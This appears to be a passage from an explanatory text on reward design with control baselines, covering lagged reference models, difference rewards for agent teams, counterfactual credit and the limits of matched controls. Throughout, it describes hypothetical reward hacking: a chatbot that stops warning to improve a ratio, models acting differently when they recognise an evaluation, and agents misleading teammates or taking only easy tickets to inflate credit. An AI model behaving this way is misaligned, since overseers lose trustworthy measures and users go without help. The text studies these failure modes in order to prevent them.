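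The control model is a running average of the current model's past weights, and each update replaces one thousandth of it with the current weights. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that this lag reduces reward hacking. In their view, a control with no lag would invite degenerate strategies, and a frozen one would become too different from the improving model. After a lasting change in the current model's weights, the average takes about 690 updates to move halfway to the new values. If the current model became worse at predicting without a thought, the control would therefore eventually become worse too.

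Their training algorithm gives stronger protection because it samples several thoughts for the same word and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose one thought leads to a probability of 30% and another to 24%. Their rewards are 0.41 and 0.18 against a control of 20%, and 1.10 and 0.88 against a control of 10%. The gap is about 0.22 either way, because both thoughts share the same control and it cancels out. The model therefore gains nothing in training from making the control worse, whatever the lag.

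Training a small model this way raised its average score on maths and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary further training on the same text raised it to only 30.9%. After both versions had the same additional training, the first still scored higher, at 42.5% compared with 39.9%.

A frozen control is suitable when its only purpose is to estimate what would have happened anyway. It would be a mistake for the medicine chatbot, because avoiding false alarms is part of its job. If the control stayed at the old version's false-alarm rate of 10%, a new version that warned about everything would score a difference of 90 points. The current chatbot therefore has to be tested on the harmless requests as well.

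The control can also be an outcome the agent cannot influence. A health service could introduce the chatbot in one of two similar towns, chosen at random, and compare their rates of harmful drug interactions. The chatbot cannot raise the rate in a town where nobody uses it. This test is slow, however, and two towns are too few to rule out chance.

Floors limit how far the agent can distort either rate. The designer could require warnings on at least 30% of risky requests, and count any false-alarm rate below 5% as 5% when calculating the ratio. The chatbot that warns on 6% of risky requests and 1% of safe ones would then fail the requirement, and its ratio would be 1.2 instead of 6. In the picture example, the designer could require at least 50% accuracy without the picture. That floor would need to rise as the model improved, because a model capable of 60% could otherwise gain ten points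 by dropping to 50%.

Whatever reward they use, developers should publish both rates and the number of cases behind each. Readers who see the rates fall from 30% and 10% to 6% and 1% can tell that the chatbot has mostly stopped warning people, which they could not tell from the ratio alone. Publishing these figures makes the result much harder to mistake for progress, although the incentive to game the reward remains in training.

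### Difference rewards

When several agents work as a team, a designer can build a control into each agent's reward by calculating what the team would have achieved without it. Wolpert and Tumer developed the idea in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). If $G(z)$ is the team's score when its members take the joint action $z$, agent $i$ receives

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i).$$

Here $z_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, and $c_i$ is a fixed default action for agent $i$, such as doing nothing. Wolpert and Tumer called this type of reward the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born. Later researchers call it a difference reward.

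Suppose two help-desk agents can each work on an urgent ticket worth 10 points or a routine one worth 6, and a second agent on the same ticket adds no points. Agent 1 takes the urgent ticket.

| Agent 2's choice | Team score | Value of agent 2's own ticket | Agent 2's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent ticket | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Routine ticket | 16 | 6 | 16 − 10 = 6 |

If agents earned the value of their own tickets, both would choose the urgent one. The difference reward makes agent 2 take the routine ticket, which is best for the team. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent 2 does, so any choice that raises the team's score raises agent 2's reward by the same amount. Agent 2 cannot raise its reward by performing badly in the control, because it takes no action there.

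Giving every agent the whole team score would also favour the right choice, but the signal would be noisy. In a team of 100, most changes in the score come from the other 99 agents, so each agent has trouble learning how its own actions affect the score.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested such rewards with a team score that was itself a ratio. Each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the team tried to minimise the average error

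$$\epsilon = \frac{\left|\sum_j n_j a_j\right|}{\sum_j n_j},$$

where $a_j$ is the error of device $j$, and $n_j$ is 1 if the set includes it and 0 otherwise. Agents that all received the team score learned poorly. The best results came from a variant called the aristocrat utility, which replaces the fixed default with an average over the actions the agent might have taken. With 1,000 devices, its error was up to 20 times smaller than that of a simple search.

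The variant is useful because a default action can be hard to choose, as *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out. But it makes the control depend on the agent's own habits again. If agent 2 takes each ticket half the time, the average team score is 13, and choosing the routine ticket earns a credit of 3. If it chooses that ticket only 10% of the time, the average is 10.6 and the credit rises to 5.4. Agent 2 gains nothing from this, because the credits and debits average zero under either habit. Training uses them only to identify which action was better than usual.

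#### Calculating the missing outcome

A difference reward depends on what would have happened without an agent's work. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) obtained this from a simulator in which eight agents fight a spreading fire. The simulator replays each step with the same random events but without one agent's work, and that agent's credit is the extra burning that results. An agent that treats the same area in the same way as a teammate gets no credit. Over eight runs, average burning was 26.6% with a shared reward and 20.9% with the difference reward.

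Many systems cannot replay events, so designers train a second model, a critic, to estimate the outcome a replay would have shown. In Moghaddasi's experiments, agents trained with such estimates did no better than agents trained with the shared reward. The critics' predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the team's results, but their estimates of the credit due to individual actions were 9 to 42 times too large. One action has a small effect compared with the whole result, so a critic can badly misjudge that effect and still predict the result accurately.

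Removing one agent is also a poor test when a task needs several. If two agents must push together to move a box, removing an agent that pushes alone changes nothing, so that agent earns nothing and neither has a reason to start. Moghaddasi describes an existing remedy that adds imaginary copies of the agent and measures how the team's score changes.

Researchers have begun to use difference rewards for teams of language models, where the outcome without a given agent is harder to define because the models read one another's work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) requires that the control not depend on what the removed agent wrote in that run. Otherwise the agent could lower the control score by misleading its teammates. For agents that act in turn, *COSAC* (2026) compares each action with a baseline that uses only what happened before the action,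 and counts later agents' reactions as part of the action's effect.

Removal can also create an unnatural situation. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe one region of a scan, and another agent combines their descriptions into a report. Removing one description would give the combining agent an input unlike those it normally receives. The change in the report's quality would then depend on how well that agent handles incomplete input, as well as on how useful the description was.

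### What matching cannot do

Matching removes only the differences that the designer thinks of. If the dangerous medicines have less common names than the harmless ones, the chatbot can earn a high contrast score by warning about unfamiliar names. A designer who suspects this can add harmless medicines with uncommon names to the control, but other differences may remain. The length correction for win rates had this weakness, since it did not stop a constant reply from exploiting the judge in another way.

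A contrast also stops measuring the feature of interest if the agent can tell the conditions apart by something else. Wang and colleagues found that hiding the entire image made a worse control than hiding 60% of it, and led to faster collapse. They explain that hiding the whole image encourages the model to attend to the image whatever its content. If the control is completely black, the model can distinguish the conditions without understanding what the picture shows. Similarly, models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. A chatbot that recognises the format of the test requests could warn about every dangerous pair in the test and none in ordinary use.

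Even a perfect control cannot correct a bad goal. Suppose two help-desk agents receive 50 tickets each, and the team's score is its resolution rate. If both accept every ticket and each resolves 30, the team's rate is 60%. The rate would also be 60% without agent 1, so agent 1's difference reward is zero. If agent 1 instead accepts only its 20 easiest tickets and resolves 19, the team's rate rises to 49 out of 70, or 70%. Agent 1's difference reward rises to ten points, even though 11 fewer customers get help.
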